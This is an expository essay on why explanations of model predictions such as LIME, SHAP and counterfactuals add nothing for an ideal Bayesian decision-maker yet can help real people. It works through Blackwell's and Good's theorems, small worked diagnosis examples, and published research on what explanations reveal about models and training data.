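# Why explanations of model predictions can improve human decisions even though they add nothing for an ideal Bayesian agent

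## What is the puzzle about explanations and ideal reasoners?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why a predictive model produced a particular output. Much of this work aims to improve decisions. A physician, for example, might use a scan and a model's risk score to decide whether to order a biopsy, and judges setting bail and bank officers reviewing loan applications face similar choices. The model supplies a prediction and an explanation, such as a list of the symptoms that most influenced the prediction or a coloured patch on the scan, and the person makes the final decision. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual hope that the explanation helps the person know when to trust the model and when to be sceptical, for instance when the explanation makes no sense.

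The explanation contains no information about the patient that the physician does not already have, because a program computes it from the scan and the prediction. Someone who could draw every correct conclusion from the scan would learn nothing more about the patient from the explanation. So either explanations of this kind are useless for such decisions, or they help because real physicians cannot draw all of those conclusions themselves.

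### The parts of a decision

The *state*, S, is the unknown fact on which the quality of the decision depends, here whether the patient has the disease. The *features*, X, are the recorded facts about the case, here the scan and perhaps some blood results. The model turns the features into a *prediction*, Ŷ, which may be a label ("disease") or a risk score. An *explanation*, Z, is a further output that a program computes from X and Ŷ to show why the model predicted as it did. A *signal* is anything that may carry information about the state and that a person observes before deciding. X, Ŷ and Z are all signals, and so is a colleague's opinion.

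A utility function assigns a number to each combination of action and state. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. The utility is −100 for going without one in the rain, −50 for carrying one on a dry day, and 0 for the other two outcomes. If p is the probability of rain, the expected utility is −100p without the umbrella and −50(1 − p) with it, so taking it is better when p exceeds one third. The decision whether to do a biopsy has the same structure, but the threshold is much lower if missing a cancer is much worse than doing a needless procedure. A signal that raises p from 0.6 to 0.8 is informative, but it has no value for the umbrella decision because the person would take the umbrella either way.

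The *information model* is the joint probability distribution of the signals and the state: how often each combination of scan, prediction, explanation and disease occurs among patients of this sort. The *ideal agent* is a Bayesian who knows the information model, updates without error or cost, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. On observing a signal v she gives each state s the probability P(v, s) / P(v), and then picks the best action a for those probabilities. Her expected utility, averaged over everything the signal V might turn out to be, is the *benchmark score*:

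$$R(V) = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[u(a,S) \mid V=v]\right]$$

Without a signal, she must choose the same action for every patient, so she picks the one that does best on average. Her score is then R(∅), the *baseline*.

Nobody reasons exactly like an ideal Bayesian agent, but the agent serves as a standard for human decisions. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) use it this way in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They point out that under this standard, a decision is judged by the information available at the time rather than its outcome. Carrying an umbrella on a day that stays dry was not a mistake if rain was likely enough in the morning.

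The assumption that people know the information model is a strong one, though. A physician picks up something like it over years of practice, while a participant in an experiment gets it, if at all, from the instructions and a few examples. Hullman and her co-authors reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants, in at least one condition, enough information for a rational agent to identify the best response.

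*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the same agent as a benchmark. Access to an AI signal can never lower her performance, though it may lower a person's, because she knows how much of the model's output repeats what she already knew and discounts it accordingly.

### What the explanations look like

A common kind of explanation gives each feature an importance score. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one such method, LIME, with the example of a model that predicts flu. A doctor sees a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. To produce this list, LIME makes many copies of the case with some parts removed, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation.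 They describe how the model behaves for cases similar to this patient's and may be quite wrong for other cases.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP a year later. SHAP divides the difference between the model's prediction for a case and its average prediction among the features. If the features become known one at a time, each new one shifts the expected prediction by an amount that depends on which features came earlier. A feature's score is its average shift over all possible orders, and the scores add up exactly to the difference. Guo and colleagues have since built a variant whose scores measure how each feature affects the value of the information that people's own decisions lack.

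Importance scores for text usually appear as highlighted words. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Some participants saw highlights on the ten words in each review that a linear classifier weighted most heavily, and in one version the heavier words were a darker blue. Lai and Tan did not show whether a word pointed towards "genuine" or "fake", since that would have revealed the prediction. Other participants saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake review from the training data for comparison. Bansal and colleagues also highlighted words in beer and book reviews, but they used explanations written in sentences for questions from the American law school admission test, because highlights cannot easily show that one statement contradicts another.

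A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the features that would have changed the model's output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the bank would have offered the loan if that income had been £45,000. In their medical example, a model scores women's risk of diabetes from eight measurements, and the explanation for one woman is the insulin level at which her score would have been about 0.5. A search procedure finds the nearest altered case with the desired output, using a distance measure that favours changing few features. Wachter and colleagues were thinking mainly of rejected applicants, who want to understand the decision, contest it or do better next time. The puzzle instead concerns the loan officer or physician who uses the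 explanation to judge the case.

These displays look different, but each is the output of a fixed procedure that takes the features and the prediction as input, with the model and its training data held constant.

### The puzzle

The ideal agent sees the features and knows the information model, so she already has the correct probability of disease given everything in the scan. The predictive model computed its prediction from those same features, and the explanation is a function of the features and the prediction. Showing her the explanation therefore changes neither her probabilities nor her action, and her score stays the same: R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ). This follows from a classical theorem about comparing signals. Yet researchers design such explanations to improve decisions, and run experiments to see whether they do. Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman stated the puzzle formally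 in a paper that first appeared in June 2025. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about that work, Hullman writes that "the rational agent gets no value at all from the explanations". She suspects that this is why some authors have concluded that such explanations cannot be useful. She and her co-authors conclude that they can still help people extract information they would otherwise miss.

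Philosophers have also judged ordinary explanations by their worth to the person who receives them. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose friend Bob asks why she is so tanned. "I was just in Rome!" is a good answer because Bob can infer that it was sunny and that she spent time outside. It is a worse answer if he knows that it rained in Rome all week. On this account, an explanation may even cite a fact that the listener already knows. If Bob already knew about the trip, hearing that it was the *cause* would still tell him that Rome was sunny, since without sun the trip could not have given Alice a tan. The ideal agent differs from Bob because she already has every fact about the patient that the program computing Z has, and she has no inferences left to draw.

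Hullman distinguishes two ways an explanation can help people who are not ideal agents. One is by giving information about the state itself, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. An ideal agent with the features could also calculate this probability, unless it rests on data the agent lacks, but a physician can use it without calculating anything. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often leave such uncertainty estimates out of explainable AI.

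The other way is indirect. Importance scores and highlights have to rely on it because they contain no probability of disease. The physician has her own idea of how features relate to disease, and the explanation lets her compare it with the model's use of the same features. She may look at the scan again if a highlight falls on a shadow she had overlooked, or discount the prediction if the highlight falls on a patch she knows to be harmless. Hullman calls this "unlocking" information.

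Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Any reader can see that a word from a message header has nothing to do with religion, but the accuracy figure does not reveal that the classifier depends on it. An agent who already fully understood the classifier would not have needed LIME to find this.

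The indirect route requires a person who has some relevant knowledge but has not extracted all the information in the scan. Someone who doesn't know how shadows relate to disease has nothing to compare the highlight with, and someone who has already extracted everything from the scan has nothing more to gain from it. Between these extremes, the benefit depends on how well the person's own understanding fits what the explanation shows and on how her reasoning departs from the ideal. There are several competing models of that departure.

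### A case small enough to compute

Suppose a patient may have both, either or neither of two findings, x1 and x2, and that the four combinations are equally common. The disease is rare with neither finding, fairly uncommon with exactly one, and very likely with both. A crude model predicts disease whenever at least one finding is present. The explanation names the finding that counted most towards the prediction. This is x2 whenever x2 is present, x1 when only x1 is present, and "none" when both are absent.

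| x1 | x2 | Share of patients | Probability of disease | Prediction (Ŷ) | Explanation (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 1/4 | 0.1 | no disease | none |
| present | absent | 1/4 | 0.3 | disease | x1 |
| absent | present | 1/4 | 0.3 | disease | x2 |
| present | present | 1/4 | 0.9 | disease | x2 |

Over all patients, the probability of disease is 0.4. The physician diagnoses either "disease" or "no disease", with a utility of 1 if she is correct and 0 if she is wrong, so her expected score is the share of correct diagnoses. "Disease" is therefore the better diagnosis when the probability of disease is above 0.5. In the two middle rows, the model predicts disease for patients who are more often healthy than not.

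The rule for the explanation simplifies what SHAP gives for this model. If a prediction of disease counts as 1 and a prediction of no disease as 0, the average prediction is 0.75. Suppose a patient has only x1. If x1 becomes known first, the expected prediction rises from 0.75 to 1, because one finding is enough, and the absence of x2 then changes nothing. If the absence of x2 becomes known first, the expected prediction falls to 0.5, and x1 then raises it to 1. Averaged over the two orders, the contribution is (0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375 for x1, which therefore counted most, and (0 − 0.25)/2 = −0.125 for x2. The two add up to 0.25, the amount by which this prediction exceeds the average.

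When both findings are present, they tie at 0.125 each, and naming x2 is only a convention for breaking the tie. Under this convention, the physician can infer from "x1" that the patient has x1 alone, but "x2" could mean a disease probability of either 0.3 or 0.9.

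## Why does an explanation add nothing for an ideal Bayesian agent?

The ideal agent's score in the small case depends on what she sees before she makes the diagnosis. With a finite number of signals and states, the benchmark score is a sum:

$$R(V) = \sum_{v} p(v)\, \max_{a} \sum_{s} p(s \mid v)\, u(a,s)$$

The maximum is inside the outer sum because she can choose a different action after each observation. For the baseline, R(∅), she has to average over all patients before maximising.

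For the diagnosis, the maximum is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability of disease given what she has seen. With no signal, p is 0.4 for every patient, so she always answers "no disease" and is right 60% of the time.

Suppose she sees only the prediction. For the quarter of patients whose prediction is "no disease", p is 0.1 and she is right 90% of the time. For the other three quarters, p is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.9)/3 = 0.5, and she is right half the time whatever she answers. Her score is 1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.5 = 0.60, the same as with no signal.

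If she sees only the explanation, "none" gives p = 0.1 and "x1" gives p = 0.3. The explanation "x2" covers equal numbers of patients with x2 alone and with both findings, so p is 0.6 and she answers "disease". Her score is 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.70.

| What the ideal agent sees | Probability of disease (share of patients) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 (all) | 0.60 |
| Prediction | 0.1 (1/4), 0.5 (3/4) | 0.60 |
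| Explanation | 0.1 (1/4), 0.3 (1/4), 0.6 (1/2) | 0.70 |
| Features | 0.1 (1/4), 0.3 (1/2), 0.9 (1/4) | 0.80 |
| Features, prediction and explanation | 0.1 (1/4), 0.3 (1/2), 0.9 (1/4) | 0.80 |

Economists define the value of information as the score with a signal minus the score without it. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) traces this definition to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). For this diagnosis, the prediction is worth 0, the explanation 0.10 and the features 0.20. Once she has the features, the prediction and the explanation add nothing.

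### The direct proof

Take a patient with features x, prediction ŷ and explanation z. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state s given all three is

$$p(s \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = p(s \mid x, \hat{y}) \times \frac{p(z \mid x, \hat{y}, s)}{p(z \mid x, \hat{y})}$$

The fraction is the only place where the explanation could make a difference. Its numerator is the probability of this explanation among patients who share these features, this prediction and the state s. Its denominator is the same probability without regard to the state. But the program that computes z has only x and ŷ to work with, so it gives the same explanation to a sick patient and a healthy one whose features and prediction are the same. Both probabilities are 1, the fraction is 1, and

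$$p(s \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = p(s \mid x, \hat{y})$$

The agent's probabilities are the same with and without the explanation, so her actions have the same expected utilities and she takes the same action. This holds for every patient and therefore on average, so R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ). This result is Proposition 1 of *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025).

The proof also works for explanation methods that involve chance, such as LIME, which draws its altered copies of the case at random and may give slightly different weights on two runs. If a certain list of weights comes up 20% of the time for these features and this prediction, it comes up that often whether or not the patient is ill, so the fraction is 0.2/0.2, or 1.

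Guo and her co-authors add a corollary about the prediction. If the agent's features include everything the model takes as input, she could compute ŷ from x, and the same argument gives R(X, Ŷ) = R(X). But if the model uses a laboratory value that the physician cannot see, its prediction may well inform even an ideal agent. The argument about explanations still holds when the physician has examined the patient and knows things the model does not. Guo and her co-authors count these as part of X, and the explanation is still a function of X and Ŷ.

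Together, the two results give R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X). Nobody who sees the features, the prediction and the explanation can do better on average than an ideal agent who sees only the features, so Guo and colleagues use R(X) as the upper bound on human performance.

An ideal agent with all the model's inputs has no use for the model's predictions either. This corollary weakens the case for using the proposition to dismiss explanations. If redundancy were a reason to withhold explanations from physicians, it would be an equally good reason to withhold predictions, and algorithmic advice about cases people can already see would be pointless.

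### Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

Guo and colleagues derive their proposition differently, using a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. The theorem can be used to compare any two signals, even when neither contains the other.

A *garbling* of a signal is a second signal produced from it by a fixed rule, possibly with added noise, without looking at the state again. Write σ₁(v | s) for the probability of observing v when the state is s, and σ₂(w | s) for the same thing with the second signal. The second is a garbling of the first if there are probabilities Γ(w | v), which do not depend on s, such that

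$$\sigma_2(w \mid s) = \sum_v \Gamma(w \mid v)\, \sigma_1(v \mid s) \quad \text{for every } s$$

In the small case, Γ turns the features into the explanation by replacing "both findings" with "x2", "x1 alone" with "x1", and so on. No such rule can turn the explanation back into the features. To recover the features from "x2", someone would have to guess whether the patient has x2 alone, which is true of 25% of patients with that explanation who have the disease and 87.5% of those who don't. A rule that does not depend on the state has to use one percentage for both groups, so it cannot reproduce the features.

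By Blackwell's theorem, V₂ is a garbling of V₁ exactly when the ideal agent does at least as well with V₁ as with V₂ in every decision problem (every prior and every utility function). *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) gives the theorem's conditions as finitely many states and bounded losses.

A physician who makes the best use of a scan will do at least as well as a colleague who has only the explanation. She could run the explanation program on the scan herself and act on the output alone, and she would then do exactly as well as her colleague.

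The other direction is harder to prove. Perez-Richet (2017), in *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem*, bases a short proof on the joint distributions of actions and states that a person can produce with a given signal. In an argument of this kind, each possible action is to announce a value of V₂. Someone who observes V₂ can announce it truthfully, which produces a certain joint distribution of announcements and states. If someone who observes only V₁ can produce the same distribution, her rule for choosing announcements is a garbling of V₁ into V₂. If she can't, this distribution lies outside the set of those she can produce. That set is convex, because she can toss a coin to decide between any two rules, so a hyperplane separates it from the point outside. The hyperplane has one coefficient for each pair of announcement and state, so its coefficients form a utility function, under which V₂ has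 the higher score.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the easy direction for any number of states. He proved the converse only for two states, such as "disease" and "no disease", and wrote that he did not know whether it held in general. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the general equivalence and removed an earlier restriction to finitely many outcomes. Some writers also credit Sherman and Stein, and *On Experiments* (2025) calls the result the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem.

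Proposition 1 holds because the signals (X, Ŷ) and (X, Ŷ, Z) are garblings of each other. A fixed rule can turn (X, Ŷ) into (X, Ŷ, Z) by appending the computed explanation, and another can recover (X, Ŷ) by deleting it. Each signal is therefore at least as good as the other, so their scores are equal.

The proof has to be about the combined signal, because showing that Z alone is a garbling of the features would not be enough. Suppose two colleagues are equally good at reading scans and, given the patient's true state, make their mistakes independently. Each opinion is a garbling of the other, since both have the same probabilities in each state. Yet two opinions that agree are stronger evidence than one, and for some decisions the second is worth having. An explanation differs from a second colleague's opinion because, among patients with the same features and prediction, its errors are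 unrelated to the disease.

The direct proof doesn't need the theorem, which is useful mainly for its converse. If the features, prediction and explanation together are not a garbling of the features and prediction alone, then an ideal agent would expect to do better with the explanation in at least one decision problem. We can therefore say exactly when the redundancy result fails, and in practice its assumptions can fail in several ways.

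The theorem also limits what we can say about explanations without specifying a decision. Paxton (2026) points out in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* that the ranking is only a partial order, because for many pairs of signals neither is a garbling of the other, and which one is better depends on the decision.

A report that shows only whether x2 is present gives p = 0.6 for half the patients and p = 0.2 for the other half. With this report the agent scores 0.70 for the diagnosis, against 0.60 with the prediction. But the prediction can be the better signal for a different decision, such as the biopsy that Guo and colleagues use as an example. A biopsy is worth 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it does not, and leaving the patient alone is worth a fixed amount, say 0.15. The agent should then order a biopsy whenever p exceeds 0.15. With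 the report she orders one for everybody and scores 0.40. With the prediction she skips it for the quarter of patients whose p is 0.1, and scores 1/4 × 0.15 + 3/4 × 0.5 = 0.4125.

In the small case, however, the explanation is at least as good as the prediction for *every* decision. It is "none" exactly when the model predicts no disease, so anyone can infer the prediction from it. Not all explanations reveal the prediction, and Lai and Tan's highlights, for example, did not.

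### Can a redundant signal do the ideal agent harm?

A theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 guarantees that free information never lowers the ideal agent's expected utility.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer to bet on a probability based on more evidence when one based on less is also correct relative to its evidence. For example, a horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's answer and traces it to several forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. In Hosiasson's example, a card lies face down. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13, but someone who notices a mark on its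 back, and knows that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, will use 1/5 instead.

The proof compares a sum of maxima with the maximum of a sum:

$$R(V) = \sum_v \max_a \sum_s p(v,s)\,u(a,s) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_v \sum_s p(v,s)\,u(a,s) = R(\varnothing)$$

On the left, the agent chooses the best action separately for each observation, while on the right she chooses one action for all of them. She could also choose that same action after every observation on the left, so the left side cannot be smaller. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation in the United States. A government that could give each state the tax regime that maximizes its residents' total net income would do at least as well by that measure as one that had to apply a single regime to the whole country.

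The same inequality holds if the agent already knows x and ŷ and then observes z, so R(X, Ŷ, Z) cannot be lower than R(X, Ŷ). This half of Proposition 1 does not depend on how the explanation is made, because it holds for any signal the agent can observe without penalty.

A signal raises the agent's score only if it sometimes changes what she should do. If she doesn't see the features, her best diagnosis is still "no disease" after the explanation "none" or "x1". After "x2", she should switch to "disease", which is right for 60% of those patients instead of 40%. Half of all patients get "x2", so the explanation raises her score by 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.10 overall.

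There is no gain when one action is among the best after every observation. Torsell writes that there is a gain unless the whole set of best actions is the same after every observation, which is slightly too strong. In the small case, only one diagnosis is best after the prediction "no disease", and the two diagnoses tie after "disease". The sets differ, but the score stays at 0.60.

Good's theorem is about averages. An agent who sees only the explanation will diagnose disease in patients who have x2 alone, even though 70% of them are healthy. She would have done better for these patients with no signal. She still does better on average because her gains for the patients with both findings outweigh this loss.

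The theorem also assumes that the evidence is "free". Ahmed and Salow stress that this means looking at it takes no time or money and forgoes no other opportunity, and that looking must not affect anything the action's success depends on. The theorem further assumes that the agent updates as a Bayesian and then maximises expected utility. Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's premises are open to dispute even with these conditions.

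When people don't update as Bayesians, ranking signals by garbling usually doesn't agree with ranking them by value. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) considers people who act on distorted beliefs and measures their expected utility using the correct ones. In this setting, the two rankings agree only if the updating rule is "divisible", which essentially means Bayesian. A redundant explanation may therefore improve or worsen the decisions of a physician who is not an ideal agent.

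### Redundant is not the same as uninformative

Information theory has a similar result, the data processing inequality. It uses *mutual information*, written I(S; V), which is the average amount by which observing V reduces uncertainty about S, usually measured in bits. If Z is computed from X, then I(S; Z) is at most I(S; X). Chodrow (2019), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, proves it by splitting the information in X and Z together in two ways:

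$$I(S; X, Z) = I(S; X) + I(S; Z \mid X) = I(S; Z) + I(S; X \mid Z)$$

Given X, the explanation Z is independent of the state S, so I(S; Z | X) is zero. The first equality then reduces to I(S; X, Z) = I(S; X), which is the redundancy result in bits. Since I(S; X | Z) cannot be negative, the second equality gives the inequality I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X).

In the small case, the prediction provides about 0.10 bits of information about the disease, the explanation 0.15 and the features 0.30. The prediction changes the probability of disease from 0.4 to either 0.1 or 0.5, but it does not improve the diagnosis because neither probability makes "disease" the better answer.

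Bits and benchmark scores are closely related. Chodrow describes a game in which a player reports probabilities and then loses the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Her smallest expected loss is the remaining uncertainty, so mutual information is the value of a signal in this game. The data processing inequality is thus a special case of the easy half of Blackwell's theorem. Because mutual information measures value in only this decision problem, a signal with more bits can still be less useful for another decision. The report on x2 carries 0.12 bits and the prediction carries 0.10, but the prediction was more useful for the biopsy decision.

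The proofs show that I(S; Z | X) is zero and that Z adds nothing to the score once the agent has the features. They don't determine how much Z is worth to someone who lacks the features. In the small case, Z is worth 0.10, half as much as the features, because the name of the most important finding also gives some information about which findings are present. The ideal agent knows how often each explanation occurs with disease, so she can use "x2" as evidence without seeing the patient's record.

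Guo and colleagues estimated the same quantities on real data. For the hotel reviews from Lai and Tan's experiment, an ideal agent who saw only the highlighted words or only the similar example reviews would gain roughly 40–50% as much over the baseline as one who could use the full text. In a medical example with chest X-rays, the features raised the score by about 0.12, and each of the four kinds of explanation they tried raised it by far less on its own. Similar past cases raised it more than the importance scores from LIME and SHAP did.

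These figures describe an agent who, unlike a real reader, cannot see the text or the X-ray. Chodrow mentions that processing can make a calculation tractable or improve a visualisation. Neither matters to an agent with unlimited computing power, but both may matter a great deal to a person. Some newer measures of information take limits on computation into account.

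## When does an explanation add something even for an ideal agent?

The redundancy result depends on one condition: among cases that look the same to the agent, the explanation must be independent of the state. If it fails, the explanation is valuable to her for at least one decision. The proof secures the condition with four assumptions:

- The agent sees all the features that the explanation program uses.
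- The program uses no other data that could tell her something about the state.
- She knows the predictive model, and she knows how often each combination of features occurs with the disease.
- The state is a fact about the case, such as whether the patient has the disease, rather than a fact about the model.

### Features that the agent cannot see

Suppose the physician in the small case can see x1 but not x2, because x2 is a laboratory test result that only the model receives. The probability of disease is 0.6 for patients with x1 and 0.2 for those without it, so she scores 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.70.

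The prediction does not raise this score. For patients with x1, it is always "disease". For the others, it shows whether x2 is present, but "no disease" is the better diagnosis either way. The explanation raises her score to 0.80, the same as that of an agent who sees both findings. Among patients with x1, the explanation "x1" means that x2 is absent and "x2" means that it is present, so the probability of disease is either 0.3 or 0.9.

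The gain depends on which feature the physician doesn't see. A physician who sees only x2 also scores 0.70 but gains nothing from the explanation, because the explanation is "x2" for every patient who has x2.

Security researchers have studied the same effect as a threat to privacy. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, Luo and co-workers reconstructed people's private data from SHAP reports, using services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker submits made-up cases to learn how features relate to SHAP scores, then uses that relationship to infer a stranger's data from their report. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so anyone who knows the weight and the average can solve for the value.

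### Data from outside the case

Oksuz and colleagues write an explanation as

$$e(x) = \phi(f_D, x; R)$$

where x is the case, f_D is a model trained on the data D, and R is anything else the program uses, such as a reference dataset. The redundancy proof treats the model, D and R as fixed and known. An explanation could therefore be informative because of any of the three.

Past cases usually add nothing for an agent who knows the information model. Suppose a program shows the physician the most similar earlier patient, together with that patient's confirmed diagnosis. She already knows that 30% of patients with x2 alone have the disease, and one more such patient does not change that figure. A measured error rate is also redundant, because she could have calculated it. A past case adds information only if it has some special connection to the present one, such as when the earlier patient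 is a relative with the same inherited condition.

Past cases become useful when the agent is unsure of the information model. Suppose she thinks the true rate of disease among patients with x2 alone is either 0.1 or 0.7, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Her estimate for the next such patient is still 0.3, so she answers "no disease" and expects to be right 70% of the time. If she then sees one earlier patient with x2 alone who had the disease, her estimate rises to 0.57 and she switches to "disease". If that patient did not have the disease, it falls to 0.19 and she keeps her answer. Averaged over both outcomes, she expects to be right 74% of the time. A measured error rate can help in the same way, and much more if it summarises thousands of patients.

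Some explanation methods display training cases. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, studied a method that answers each query with the training records that most influenced the prediction. When the data had many features, they could reconstruct almost the entire training set by choosing queries carefully. Such explanations contain information that the user could not compute from the current case alone.

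### An agent who does not know the model

LIME and SHAP run the model on altered versions of the case, though they do not usually show other patients. Their output therefore depends on how the model behaves on other inputs, which someone who sees only one prediction may not know.

Suppose a patient has both findings, the model predicts disease, and the physician does not know the model's rule. She considers three rules possible. All of them predict disease for this patient, so the prediction cannot tell them apart, but their SHAP scores differ:

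| The model predicts disease when | SHAP score of x1 | SHAP score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one finding is present | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| x2 is present | 0 | 0.5 |
| both findings are present | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Eight rules predict disease for this patient, and the two scores identify the right one. The shorter explanation in the small case loses this information because it names only the most important finding, which would be "x2" under each of the three rules in the table.

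Learning the rule does not by itself tell the physician anything about the patient. If she knows the true probability of disease for every combination of findings, how a model uses those findings makes no difference to her. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, make this point with causal diagrams, in which the prediction is independent of the true label given the features and the model. They conclude that an explanation can help people understand which cases the model labels positive, but that it can help them understand which cases really are positive only if they bring some knowledge of the task.

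One relevant fact is that the model learned from real patients. Suppose the physician gives equal weight to two theories of the disease. In the first, the disease is likely only when both findings, x1 and x2, are present, and its probability is then 0.9. In the second, x1 is irrelevant and the probability is 0.6 whenever x2 is present. She knows that the developers had enough data for the model to learn the better diagnosis for each combination of findings. The model would therefore predict disease only for patients with both findings if the first theory is true, and for everyone with x2 if the second is true.

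For a patient with both findings, the prediction is "disease" under either theory, and her probability is the average, 0.75. The SHAP scores then show which theory is right. If they are 0.375 and 0.375, the probability rises to 0.9, and if they are 0 and 0.5, it falls to 0.6. The diagnosis stays the same, but a treatment with serious side effects might be worthwhile only above 0.8, so the explanation is valuable for deciding whether to give it.

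The direct proof fails here because its fraction no longer equals 1. She expects equal scores for 60% of sick patients with both findings but for 50% of all patients with both findings, because sickness is itself evidence for the first theory. The fraction is therefore 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and equal scores raise her probability that the patient is sick from 0.75 to 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9.

The explanation's advantage in this example can easily disappear. A risk score of 0.9 or 0.6 instead of the label "disease" would have distinguished the two theories without any explanation, and so would running the model on a patient with x2 alone. The explanation is valuable here because it saves the physician from having to ask for either.

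### How much do explanations reveal about a model?

Research on reconstructing secret models provides some evidence. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied explanations that report the gradient, which is how fast the model's output changes as each feature changes. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one explanation reveals all of them.

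They also found an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit is active on one side of a boundary and inactive on the other, and the gradient is constant between boundaries. The algorithm searches along a line for two neighbouring inputs with different gradients. One unit's boundary must lie between them, and the difference in the gradients gives that unit's weights, up to a sign. After finding every unit, it works out the signs from the model's outputs. With h hidden units, it needs on the order of h log h gradient queries, however many features there are, while someone who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of h times the number of features in queries.

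Milli and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers. A copy of a network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them. For two much deeper networks that classify photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries needed about tenfold.

Counterfactual explanations can reveal just as much about a model. For a linear classifier and Euclidean distance, the counterfactual is the nearest case with the opposite label. It lies straight across the boundary from the original case, so the direction between the two gives the direction of the weights. Oksuz and colleagues report that later attacks used exact counterfactuals to recover linear classifiers, decision trees and random forests without error.

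The evidence for importance scores is weaker. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier attack that copied models of tabular data by using LIME and SHAP importance rankings to decide which features to alter in the next query. Across six datasets and five types of model, this worked no better overall than choosing features at random.

LIME's division of each numerical feature into ranges did help. Using the edges of these ranges in new queries raised the agreement between the copy and the original by up to 41 percentage points. But by default the edges are quartiles of a background dataset, and an attacker who calculated quartiles from his own data did about as well without any explanations. In the notation of Oksuz and colleagues, the useful information came from R rather than from the model.

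This is a good reason not to credit an explanation with everything an attack achieves, but it doesn't show that importance scores contain no information about the model. The attack used only the order of the scores, and only to choose queries. A Bayesian would use the sizes of the scores as evidence about the rule itself, as in the table above.

Explanations can also reveal information about the training data. Shokri and colleagues tried to infer whether a given record was in the training data from how much the gradient varied across features. A high variance suggests that the record lies near the model's decision boundary. Training tends to push the boundary away from the training records, so a record near it is more likely to be one the model wasn't trained on. The method worked for some datasets, but in data with few features the variance was unrelated to membership.

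### Background knowledge about the model

The physician could learn a lot from one explanation because she had already narrowed the model down to three possible rules. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) examines what happens when the range of possible models is wider.

They start with all the models that the recipient considers possible and that give the observed prediction, then remove every model that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if this narrows down the predictions on other cases. More precisely, for a random sample of cases, there must be a positive probability that the explanation rules out some previously possible pattern of predictions.

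| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP scores | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Some case with the opposite label | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
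| The nearest case with the opposite label | (informative for all of these) | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth |

The proofs of the negative results rely on complex models being flexible. Any differentiable function can be changed in a tiny region around the patient so that its gradient there takes any value, while its predictions for a sample of other patients stay the same. The gradient therefore rules out none of the possible predictions for those patients. Even a large finite number of such explanations would not help, since the function can be changed slightly around each case. The nearest counterfactual does rule out some predictions, because every case closer to the original must have the same label as the original. Programs that search for counterfactuals in practice rarely guarantee that they have found the nearest one.

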